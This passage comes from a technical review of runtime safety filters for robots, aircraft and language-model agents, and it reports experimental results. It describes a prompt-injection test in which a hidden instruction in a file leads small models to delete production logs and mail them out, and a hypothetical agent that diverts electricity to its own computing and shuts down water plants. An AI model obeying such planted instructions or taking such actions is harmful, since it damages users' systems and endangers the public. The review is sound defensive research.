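FISOR made no dangerous errors here but wrongly rejected about one viable state in eighteen. On the driving tasks, its agents earned less reward than MoViL's, as expected of a cautious filter, but they also had a higher average violation cost and exceeded the limit on one task. A good error rate on a small system is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform on larger ones.

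Rejecting more states does not always make an agent safer. On one drone task, Wang and Zhang raised the minimum chance of success that MoViL requires to keep a state. Violations and reward both fell as this minimum rose to 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, reward fell further but violations rose again, perhaps because the filter rejected good actions and relied more often on its unproven substitutes.

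Error rates like those in the table count all states equally, but which states matter depends on where the agent goes and what it proposes there. The hovering craft's filter missed 43 per cent of the admissible pairs with almost no loss of performance, because the craft's policy had little use for them. Similarly, a filter that misjudges only 0.42 per cent of unviable states could fail often if those states lie on a high-reward shortcut, since training would teach the agent to take it. A designer should measure violations with the agent that will use the filter, and repeat the test whenever the agent learns something new.

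## Tests on robots and experience with a collision-avoidance system in aircraft

Tests on physical robots include the effects of delayed sensors, imperfect joints and uneven floors, which a simulator may leave out. But these tests are slow, and researchers often manage only ten or twenty runs per condition.

### Walking robots and simulated attacks

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictive filter for two four-legged robots, the Spirit S40 and the Go2. The norm is that only the robot's feet may touch the ground. Such a robot has 36 state variables, far too many to compute a kernel on a grid, so the researchers trained two neural networks against each other in a simulator. A safety network moved the legs to keep the robot upright, while an attack network pushed the torso with up to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, to make it fall.

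While the physical robot walks, the filter runs a simulation of the next three seconds about 3.5 times a second. The simulated robot takes the proposed walking action, then switches to the safety network while the attack network pushes it. If the simulated robot reaches a stable crouch without falling, the real robot keeps walking. Otherwise, the safety network takes over.

The simulation has to end in the crouch because a fall that would happen after the look-ahead ends may already be unavoidable. In simulated tests with a look-ahead of only a tenth of a second, the robot never fell when using this filter, though the filter intervened more often. With short look-aheads, the robot fell more often with a filter that checked only for falls within the look-ahead than with no filter.

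Nguyen and colleagues then had the S40 walk to a goal while somebody tugged it with a rope. They also had it cross a slope and foam mounds that the filter's model did not include. Without the filter, the robot fell in all ten tugging runs and in five of ten runs on rough ground. With the filter, it fell in three tugging runs and never on rough ground. All three falls involved tugs stronger than the 50 newtons used in training. The filter also slowed the robot. Successful crossings of the rough ground took an average of 41 seconds with the filter and 16 seconds without it.

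The Go2 fell in all ten tugging runs without the filter and in two of ten with it. With the manufacturer's walking controller and no filter, it fell in three of ten. The filter therefore made a fragile gait about as robust as a good commercial one. The researchers had written the fragile gait by hand, so these runs do not show how the filter would affect a learned gait.

Nguyen and colleagues caution against fine comparisons, because nobody can pull a rope exactly the same way twice. A person with a rope is also unlikely to find the most damaging tug. In simulation, the robot stayed upright in only 3 per cent of 1,000 runs against a new attack network trained specifically to defeat the finished filter, compared with 84 to 89 per cent under random pushes. The researchers advise against relying on the filter alone in any system where a failure would be catastrophic.

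### Filtering actions from camera images

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The filter was trained on camera images because nobody has usable equations for how sweets move in a soft bag. If the arm jerks the closed end upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none has fallen yet.

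The researchers recorded 1,000 random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. They used these recordings to train a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change that list. They trained a second network on hand-labelled images to recognise spills. They then trained a safety value function and a fallback policy entirely inside the world model. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the fallback if the predicted value is too low.

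A simulated test with a robot arm and two blocks shows that such a filter can detect an unviable state before any violation is visible. The value function flagged the scene at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the network for recognising failures flagged it at step 28, when they had fallen over.

Nakamura and colleagues also used a simulated car for which they could compute the kernel on a grid. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car.

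On the physical arm, the researchers tested two policies learned from human demonstrations. The weak policy was trained on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. The strong policy was trained on demonstrations in which they gripped the bag in the middle. The table combines these results with those for the walking robots.

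| Test | Policy behind the filter | Violations without filter | Violations with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40, rope tugs | Hand-written | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| S40, rough ground | Hand-written | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Go2, rope tugs | Hand-written | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Arm and sweets, weak policy | Learned | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Arm and sweets, strong policy | Learned | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

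Three of the four remaining spills with the weak policy involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder the strong policy, which suggests it was reasonably permissive. A difference as large as that between 11 and 4 spills would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so the filter very probably helped. But 15 runs are too few to measure accurately how often it fails, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the filtered spill rate runs from 8 to 55 per cent.

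The filter still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight. With one of these bags, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move.

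An image may also lack information that a filter needs. In one experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax overheats. The wax keeps melting after the pan leaves the heat, so the arm has to lift the pan early. An ordinary camera does not measure temperature, so the researchers compared a filter that used only such a camera with one that also received infrared images.

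Even if the camera records the information a safety filter needs, the world model may discard it when it compresses the image. A safety classifier trained on top of the finished world model cannot recover that information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares filters of this design with filters that include safety labels in the world model's training and filters that add a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

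### When the model's predictions are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tried to make image-based filters more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Their filter compares each prediction with the image that arrives a moment later. It evaluates each action by the worst state in a range of possible next states, and widens that range as recent prediction errors grow.

Like Dyna-SAuR, one older filter treats disagreement among several networks as a warning. In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The older filter's networks still agreed although all were wrong, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

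Their hardware test used an arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally ended with the tomato outside the bin, and compared the new filter with three older ones in 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Nakamura and colleagues' filter rarely prevented a failure, while the new filter usually did. When the camera images arrived late, the best older filter rescued half as many runs as the new one.

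This test used recorded movements, so it did not measure how a live policy behaves after an intervention. In simulations with a live policy, the new filter left more tasks unfinished under altered conditions because the policy had never learned to resume a task after the fallback moved the arm away.

Cao and Bansal also prove a weak guarantee. With their hardware settings, in at least 75 per cent of runs, the prediction error will exceed the filter's allowance in no more than 45 per cent of steps, plus a margin that shrinks as runs get longer. The guarantee does not limit the number of violations. The filter also has to observe an error before it becomes more cautious, which can be too late, as with shield repair.

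*LEAP-CBF* (2026) tests a different departure from the model. A Go2 walked between waypoints while a small drone flew nearby. The new filter was trained for a drone that flies straight at constant speed, but in the test the drone turned towards the robot at random. When the drone turned into the robot's path, a standard Hamilton–Jacobi filter did not prevent a collision, but the new filter did.

In these tests, researchers added the filter to a finished policy or controller, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a Go2 robot with the filter on and kept it on afterwards. In the robot's game against a person, the attacker tries to reach a touchdown area, and the robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. It learned to feint past its human opponent, whereas robots trained with other safety methods left the field while turning,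 ran into the person or fell in pursuit. The filter therefore did not prevent the robot from learning to compete, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' results in simulation.

### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft have used a safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in regular service for more than a decade. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

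Auto GCAS is a predictive filter with one fixed fallback. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery manoeuvre now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

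Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, so a system that took over early would constantly interrupt them. The sharp recovery reduces these nuisance interventions because it lets the system wait longer. If an aircraft keeps a constant speed v while it pulls up at n G from a dive at angle θ, it loses a height of

(v²/g) · ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second and 30 degrees, a 5 G recovery uses about 210 metres and a 3 G recovery about 410. A system with the gentler manoeuvre would have to take over 1.6 seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be about to pull up themselves. Waiting longer has a price, however, because it leaves less room for an error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

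The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. The count of saves cannot confirm that percentage because it omits any crashes the system failed to prevent.

Counting saves also requires a judgment about what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, is sure of only one. EurAsian Times describes an F-22 incident in which the system took over at 4,520 feet above sea level, with the aircraft diving at 42 degrees and 800 miles per hour. The aircraft came no lower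 than 1,730 feet, so the pilot might still have had time to recover without help.

An unconscious pilot, such as the one in Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016), seems to be a clearer case, though unconsciousness does not make a crash certain. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who passed out in December 2025 in an aircraft without the system. It fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke the pilot, who pulled up.

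A filter can be no more dependable than the equipment that supplies its data and carries out its fallback. A former F-16 instructor points out in NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot act if the aircraft's mission computer fails, because it depends on that computer's data. Lockheed Martin also had to adapt the analogue flight controls in Taiwan's older F-16s before the system could fly the recovery.

### From human pilots to learned agents

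Auto GCAS is used with human pilots, but its design could also work for a learned policy flying the same aircraft because, as with a viability kernel, the calculation does not depend on who chooses the actions. The system works the same way whether the pilot is distracted or unconscious.

The record of saves is harder to apply to learned agents. Pilots want to survive and normally stay away from the ground without help, so the system rarely has to take over. A learned agent may come to depend on its filter, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' simulated spacecraft did. An agent that dived on every flight until the filter intervened would expose errors in the map or the recovery calculation far more often than pilots do.

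Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system, which is sensible if the pilot can see something the map does not show. For a learned agent, an override would be an action that switches off the filter, and the filter should block that action.

Auto GCAS also has an unusually good physical model, because engineers can measure how an F-16 responds to its controls and the terrain does not move. The system enforces only one norm. The arm's filter, by contrast, had to learn how a soft bag behaves from 1,300 recordings, and it failed when the contents changed. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore better evidence for filters on other well-understood vehicles than for filters that rely on learned predictions.

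Researchers can run the same robot with the filter on and off to see what difference it makes. Nobody can responsibly do that with a crewed aircraft heading for the ground, so the evidence that the system saved an aircraft depends on a reconstruction of the flight. However, air forces have years of ordinary flying in which rare conditions can arise, while a robot trial covers only the conditions its designers thought of.

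More robot runs would narrow the uncertainty, but low failure rates take a long time to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a filtered robot violates its norm in fewer than one run in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a violation. At two minutes per run, testing one policy in one set of conditions would take about 100 hours.

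## Experiments on language-model agents with filters that predict consequences

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software such as "read this file" or "send this email". Filters for aircraft and ships can use equations of motion to predict consequences, but nobody has such equations for a company's file system or a web shop, so researchers have tried logs of past tool calls, simulators, records of how the agent usually behaves, and other language models.

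### A risk certificate computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that learns from logs. The filter replaces the agent's transcript of every prompt, call and reply so far with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. These facts form the state, and the types of tool call are the actions. Another action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task safely.

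For each action in each state, the designer lists the states that might follow. A program counts how often each one followed in the logs and computes a range of probabilities consistent with the counts. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 1,000 uses without harm. In a model with 200 state-action pairs, the range for harm must extend to 6.7 per cent if all the ranges are to be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 harmless uses, the upper limit is 2.1 per cent. If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the program treats any probabilities over the listed outcomes as possible, including certain harm.

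The program then calculates an upper bound on risk. Let U₀(s) be 1 if harm has occurred in state s and 0 otherwise. For every state in which the task is still running and no harm has occurred,

Uₖ(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · Uₖ₋₁(s′)

where C(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that fit the logs. The first maximum takes the most dangerous action that the filter permits, and the second takes the most dangerous probabilities that the logs do not rule out. Robust shielding, described earlier, also guards against a range of probabilities, but it was tested with a fixed number of trials of every action, whereas this method uses whatever an agent happened to do.

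Baheri and Wei prove that, at the chosen confidence level, Uₜ at the starting state is an upper bound on the risk over t steps for every agent that takes only permitted actions. This bound, the certificate, doesn't depend on which language model chooses the actions, so a company can replace the model without recalculating it.

The program starts with every action allowed and forbids them one at a time until the certificate is within the risk limit. It tries to keep the goal reachable and prefers to forbid actions that a competent agent rarely uses.

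#### A test with known probabilities

In the first test, an agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid between opposite corners. The nine cells in the middle were unsafe, and each move had a 16 per cent chance of slipping. From 12,000 logged runs, the program built a filter with a certified risk of 0.072, below the limit of 0.10. Because Baheri and Wei had set the slip probability, they could calculate the true worst-case risk, which was 0.009. They repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

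The certificate therefore overstated the risk eightfold. Recalculating it for the same filter from 120,000 runs lowered it to 0.023. The filter was also stricter than necessary, forbidding about half of all state–action pairs, partly because the proof requires the designer to decide in advance how many uses of each action to count, and the program discards the rest. If the program could have used every record, the filter would have forbidden only a quarter of the pairs.

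#### Five filters for a file system

The second test used a simulated file system with tools for reading, writing, deleting, sending and changing permissions. The agent's task was to change a file in the production directory after receiving confirmation. It could cause harm by getting write permission in production before the confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending something out.

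Baheri and Wei built five filters from the same 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never did either. They then tested each filter against an adversary that tried to cause harm.

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
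| Forbids anything logged fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

A competent agent finished the task 99 per cent of the time with each of these filters, so ordinary use would not have shown that two of them gave no protection against an adversary. The first filter treated harm as impossible because the logs contained no examples of it.

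Because the designer had listed harm as a possible outcome, Baheri and Wei's filter could block harmful actions absent from the logs. If the designer leaves a possible outcome off the list, the guarantee fails.

#### Language models behind the filter

Baheri and Wei then put the same filter, unchanged, in front of three small Qwen2.5 language models. They ran each model at two temperatures, which control how random its choices are. In 39 of the 150 runs per agent, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the software prompted the model for another, and after four blocked calls in a row it halted the run.

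| Agent | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B model, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B model, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B model, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B model, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

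None of the 1,050 filtered runs, including those of the two agents not in the table, had an unsafe outcome. If the assumptions hold in the sandbox, the certificate implies this result, so the task success figures are more informative. At temperature 0, the 7B model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The filter stopped these attacks by blocking the deletions and did not reduce the model's success rate.

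The 3B model usually tried to obtain write permission too early. When the filter refused, the model often went back for the confirmation it had skipped, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. A filter that stopped the run at the first forbidden call would have prevented this recovery. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 always began with the same forbidden call and never finished the task. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the rates without a filter are weak evidence of how often a current agent would cause harm.

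### What the HALT action changes

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is available in every state where no harm has occurred and always leads to a safe end, so every such state is viable. As with Ray's gate, which could always block everything, a filter could allow every earlier call and block only the one that does the harm.

A state is viable if at least one future available from it is safe, but the certificate measures the worst future that the filter permits. Suppose the agent has obtained write permission in production without confirmation. It can still halt, so the state is viable. But if the filter also permits the agent to write there, the certificate must include the harm that writing could cause. The program can lower the certified risk by forbidding either the write or the earlier change of permission. In the runs with the two smaller models, the filter blocked the change of permission.

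Halting can be harmful, even in software. An agent that stops after withdrawing money from one account and before paying it into another may break a rule. The designer would have to mark HALT as unsafe in that state, and the filter would then face the ordinary viability problem of checking, before the withdrawal, that the agent could complete the transfer.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their capacity takes several days to return. If the norm is that the population must have water, a violation may already be unavoidable by the time somebody halts the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that whoever controls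 an agent's environment be responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

Robots that follow written instructions have the same problem. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports simulated tests of robot policies that had learned not to perform forbidden tasks. Some policies that took over such a task halfway through left it unfinished, but dropped the bottle they were holding. Others refused to switch on a stove when they started from the initial state, but nearly always switched it on when they took over after the task had begun.

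### A car that cannot stop

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for cases in which stopping is impossible or may itself cause an accident. The filter, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates the safety value function, which is the smallest margin to failure over time under the best policy. This value depends on the best possible future, as membership in a viability kernel does. If the value of a proposed action is negative, ReGuard replaces the action with one from its own fallback policy.

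The main test uses a simulated car that moves at a constant 10 metres per second and can only steer. It has to pass two obstacles without hitting them or leaving the road. Each steering choice lasts half a second, and the car's turning radius is 12 metres.

A car heading straight for the edge of the road needs about 12 metres to turn away. At 8 metres, it can no longer avoid leaving the road, but a monitor that checks only the next half-second step would raise no alarm, because the car will still be on the road at the end of that step.

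#### How well the filter drives

Pandya and colleagues first let each fallback policy drive the whole way. ReGuard's policy reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A comparison filter given the car's exact position and heading as numbers succeeded in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent, perhaps partly because some runs began in unviable states. GPT-4o, without special training for the task, succeeded in 31.7 per cent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5 per cent.

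ReGuard was better at recognising safe actions than dangerous ones. It correctly classified 99 per cent of proposed actions when its fallback policy could still save the car afterwards. When the fallback could not, ReGuard raised an alarm for only 56 per cent of actions and let the rest through. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed alarms to the monitor overestimating what the fallback policy can do.

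#### A monitor trained on the next step

The researchers then used ReGuard to filter other language models that were steering the car. They compared it with a monitor of the same size that they had trained to predict only whether the next step would end in failure. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with every driving model.

When the next-step monitor detected danger, it stopped the simulation. It therefore had the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without a filter. As Pandya and colleagues point out, a real car cannot leave the road network by ending a simulation, so the low failure rate is misleading.

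They also paired this monitor with a fallback policy trained to imitate the policy that had access to the car's exact position. The fallback policy had succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way, but it hardly improved the success rate when paired with the next-step monitor, because the crash was often unavoidable by the time the monitor switched to it. This is direct experimental evidence that a filter has to block actions before they lead to an unviable state, and that a good fallback policy cannot compensate for a filter that intervenes too late.

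#### Shopping and giving advice

In a second test, an agent had to bring the total of an online shopping cart below a budget of $50 before checkout. The cart held up to ten items, and the agent could remove at most five. Removing a cheap item breaks no rule, but it uses up one of the five removals and may leave no way to meet the budget. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B removed cheap items and ran out of removals with expensive items still in the cart.

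ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. The same small model met it from five before training, and GPT-4o met it from seven without special training. With only eight carts, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

In a third test, ReGuard could only give written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction in this test, so the results mainly measure how well it persuades the driver.

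### Predictions from the agent's own behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) predicts what the agent will probably do, so its filter can raise an alarm while the agent could still avoid a violation. The debate about Professor Procrastinate involves the same distinction between what an agent cannot do and what it will not do.

In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. While water heats on the stove, the user asks the robot to fetch a parcel. Going to the door breaks no rule, but the risk of a violation grows while the robot is away.

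Like Baheri and Wei's filter, ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities with no separate entries for the agent's actions. ProbGuard uses the table to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, it either halts the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it choose again.

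The table gives the results for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and ask again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, halting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour but cut completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warning the agent preserved most of the completed tasks, and so did asking again for the 3B model. However, the agent can ignore a warning, and unsafe behaviour was about five times as frequent with warnings as with halting.

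Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested how early ProbGuard could predict violations by Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. In three scenarios the warning came less than one second ahead, which is too short for many manoeuvres. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning time to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

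For each scenario or task, the researchers estimated the transition probabilities from only 30 recorded runs. They would have needed at least 185 runs, and up to 1,016 for some of the models, to be 95 per cent confident that the calculated probability of staying safe was within 10 percentage points of the true one. ProbGuard's measured results therefore come without a guarantee.

The transition probabilities also describe one particular agent. A new language model may behave differently, so a designer who switched models would need to record new runs. Baheri and Wei's certificate would remain valid after the switch. Even a warning from ProbGuard can change the behaviour that its predictions are based on.

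In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-chosen facts with a neural network that summarises the run so far. They trained it on recorded runs in which the steps before a harmful action have a risk label that increases as the action approaches. The network can learn from these labels that an agent that has found an internal file and moved it to a shared folder may be about to publish it, but the labels don't show whether the agent could still have avoided the harmful action.

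DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe long runs in its tests, and took 25 milliseconds per call. In a test with live agents, its safety rate was 72.9 per cent, and it preserved 90.4 per cent of task performance. The safety rate from the live test is a better guide to practice, because a live agent continues to act after the filter lets a step through.

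*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe dead end" as an action that breaks no rule but leaves a given robot policy no chance of completing its task safely, even if a different policy could. When an alarm signals possible trouble, the paper's method uses a prediction of the robot's behaviour to re-rank its candidate actions. In six simulated settings, this reduced the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The method can still miss a dead end if no alarm sounds.

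### Facts missing from the state

Baheri and Wei's certificate and ProbGuard's probabilities both assume that the chosen facts contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the outcomes of an action also depended on the previous state. They found no such dependence in either environment. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected this dependence in four of the seven state–action pairs with enough data.

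The test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but not that it is complete, because it misses any dependence on earlier events that the previous state does not reveal. When the researchers also took the previous action into account, the grid's logs no longer contained enough data to test any pair.

If the facts are slightly incomplete, the designer can add a safety margin. Let η be the largest amount by which the past can change an action's outcome probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Over T steps, this dependence on the past adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk. Even an η of 0.02 requires a margin of 0.10 over ten steps, which is twice the risk limit in the file-system test. The designer can estimate η only roughly from the logs.

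The list of actions can be incomplete too. Overwriting a file with nothing has the same effect as deleting it, so a filter that treats every "write" alike could miss the harm. Baheri and Wei require the state or the action type to record every detail that matters for safety. Their sandbox had only six actions, including HALT, but an agent with command-line access can delete a file in many ways.

### Predictions without a simulator

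ReGuard learned from thousands of simulated failures, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for software agents have no simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are safe. One alternative is to have a language model predict an action's consequences. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to make one project run. The project works at first, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

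For each proposed action, SafePred's language model describes the immediate result and likely long-term effects, and compares both with written rules. If every candidate action looks too risky, SafePred explains the problem and the agent plans again. Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6 per cent on two benchmarks. However, they classify all the attacks in one benchmark, WASP, as short-term risks, so the WASP results don't show whether SafePred can predict delayed harm.

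Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this kind of filter with four newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. On office-style computer tasks, blocking actions with a predicted violation raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one model and fell for the other three. Agents with the filter processed about six times as much text as unfiltered agents on the computer tasks, and three times as much on the household tasks.

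The predictions became less reliable further into the future. On recorded runs, several models detected far fewer risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy changed little. Most actions are harmless, so a model can have high accuracy while missing many dangerous ones.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. With the Qwen3.5-27B model on the computer tasks, normal predictions gave a safety score of 85.1 and a completion score of 82.4. Reversing every prediction, so that the filter blocked apparently safe actions and passed apparently dangerous ones, raised the safety score to 90.1 and cut the completion score to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a completion score.

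Another experiment replaced the predictions with the real result of trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with normal predictions. As with the next-step monitor in the car example, exact information about the next step did not prevent later violations.

### Who defines the harm

Each filter needs a definition of harm. The definition is a distance for ReGuard's car and a sum of money for the shopping cart, so a program can measure how close the agent is to a violation. Few norms for software agents have such a measure. The definition is also fixed during training, which took 66 hours on one graphics processor for the driving task and 150 for the shopping task. Pandya and colleagues leave open how to adapt a trained filter to a user with different requirements.

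SafePred can accept new rules without retraining, because a language model extracts them from written documents. But somebody still has to write a rule that covers the harm. Chen and colleagues add a general rule against actions that depart from the user's long-term goal, which the language model has to interpret in each case.

Zhao and colleagues compared predictors given the specific rules for a household task with those given only general safety guidance. With general guidance, models could still be accurate overall, but they often failed to recognise risky actions or identify which rule an action would break.

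## Experiments on language-model agents with filters compiled from written rules

Companies already have written rules for booking travel, issuing refunds and registering patients, and some now give this work to language-model agents. The rules describe what counts as a violation, so a filter for such an agent doesn't have to learn this from logs or simulated failures. But somebody has to turn the rules into conditions that a program can check at every tool call.

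### From a travel policy to a filter

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) describe a shield that starts from such a manual. In their example, an employee asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago. The company's rules require the agent to check the distance before any booking, forbid flights of less than 500 kilometres, and allow business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left.

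Language models translate the manual once, before any agent uses it. One model writes the formal rules. A second generates sample records of tool calls and labels each as compliant or not. A program checks these labels against the results of applying the formal rules and sends every disagreement to the first model, which either corrects the rules or marks the label as wrong. A third model resolves the remaining disagreements.

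Rules about the order of calls become formulas in linear temporal logic. For each route, the travel policy includes

¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

G(short distance → G ¬book flight)

F(train booked ∨ flight booked)

W means "weak until", so the agent must not book until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it must never book. The third formula requires a successful booking at some point. This is a liveness property, which blocking alone cannot enforce in a run that never ends. But these agents end a task by calling "done", and MENTOR blocks that call until the booking has succeeded.

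A program then turns the formulas into a game like the one for the corridor. The agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. For each position in the game, the program computes a strategy template, which marks unsafe tools and tools that bring the agent closer to fulfilling an outstanding duty. The agent may use any tool that is not marked unsafe.

The template covers only the choice of tool. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks the tool's arguments, such as the travel class. The business-class request fails because the employee gave no urgent reason. The solver finds that the same call would pass with an economy seat, and MENTOR sends the agent this suggestion and the rule it broke.

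Without such advice, agents often get stuck. AgentSpec, an earlier filter that enforces fixed rules, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs of a similar task, and five runs ended without a booking. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, misread a rule about asking customers to confirm changes. In one run, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

Weak models may not follow written advice, so MENTOR has a second version that acts while the model is writing a tool call. It sets to zero the probability of any token (a word or part of a word) that could only lead to a forbidden tool, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to a useful one. In one task, the small model Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving food to a patient. With written advice, it did not follow the advice, kept trying to hand over milk, and left the patient untreated.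 With the second version, it checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese.

### Results and costs for MENTOR

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs completed it and followed the manual. The table shows the share of tasks solved on parts of two benchmarks, AgentOrca and MANTRA.

| Agent | Tasks | No filter | Written advice | Token version |
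|---|---|---|---|---|
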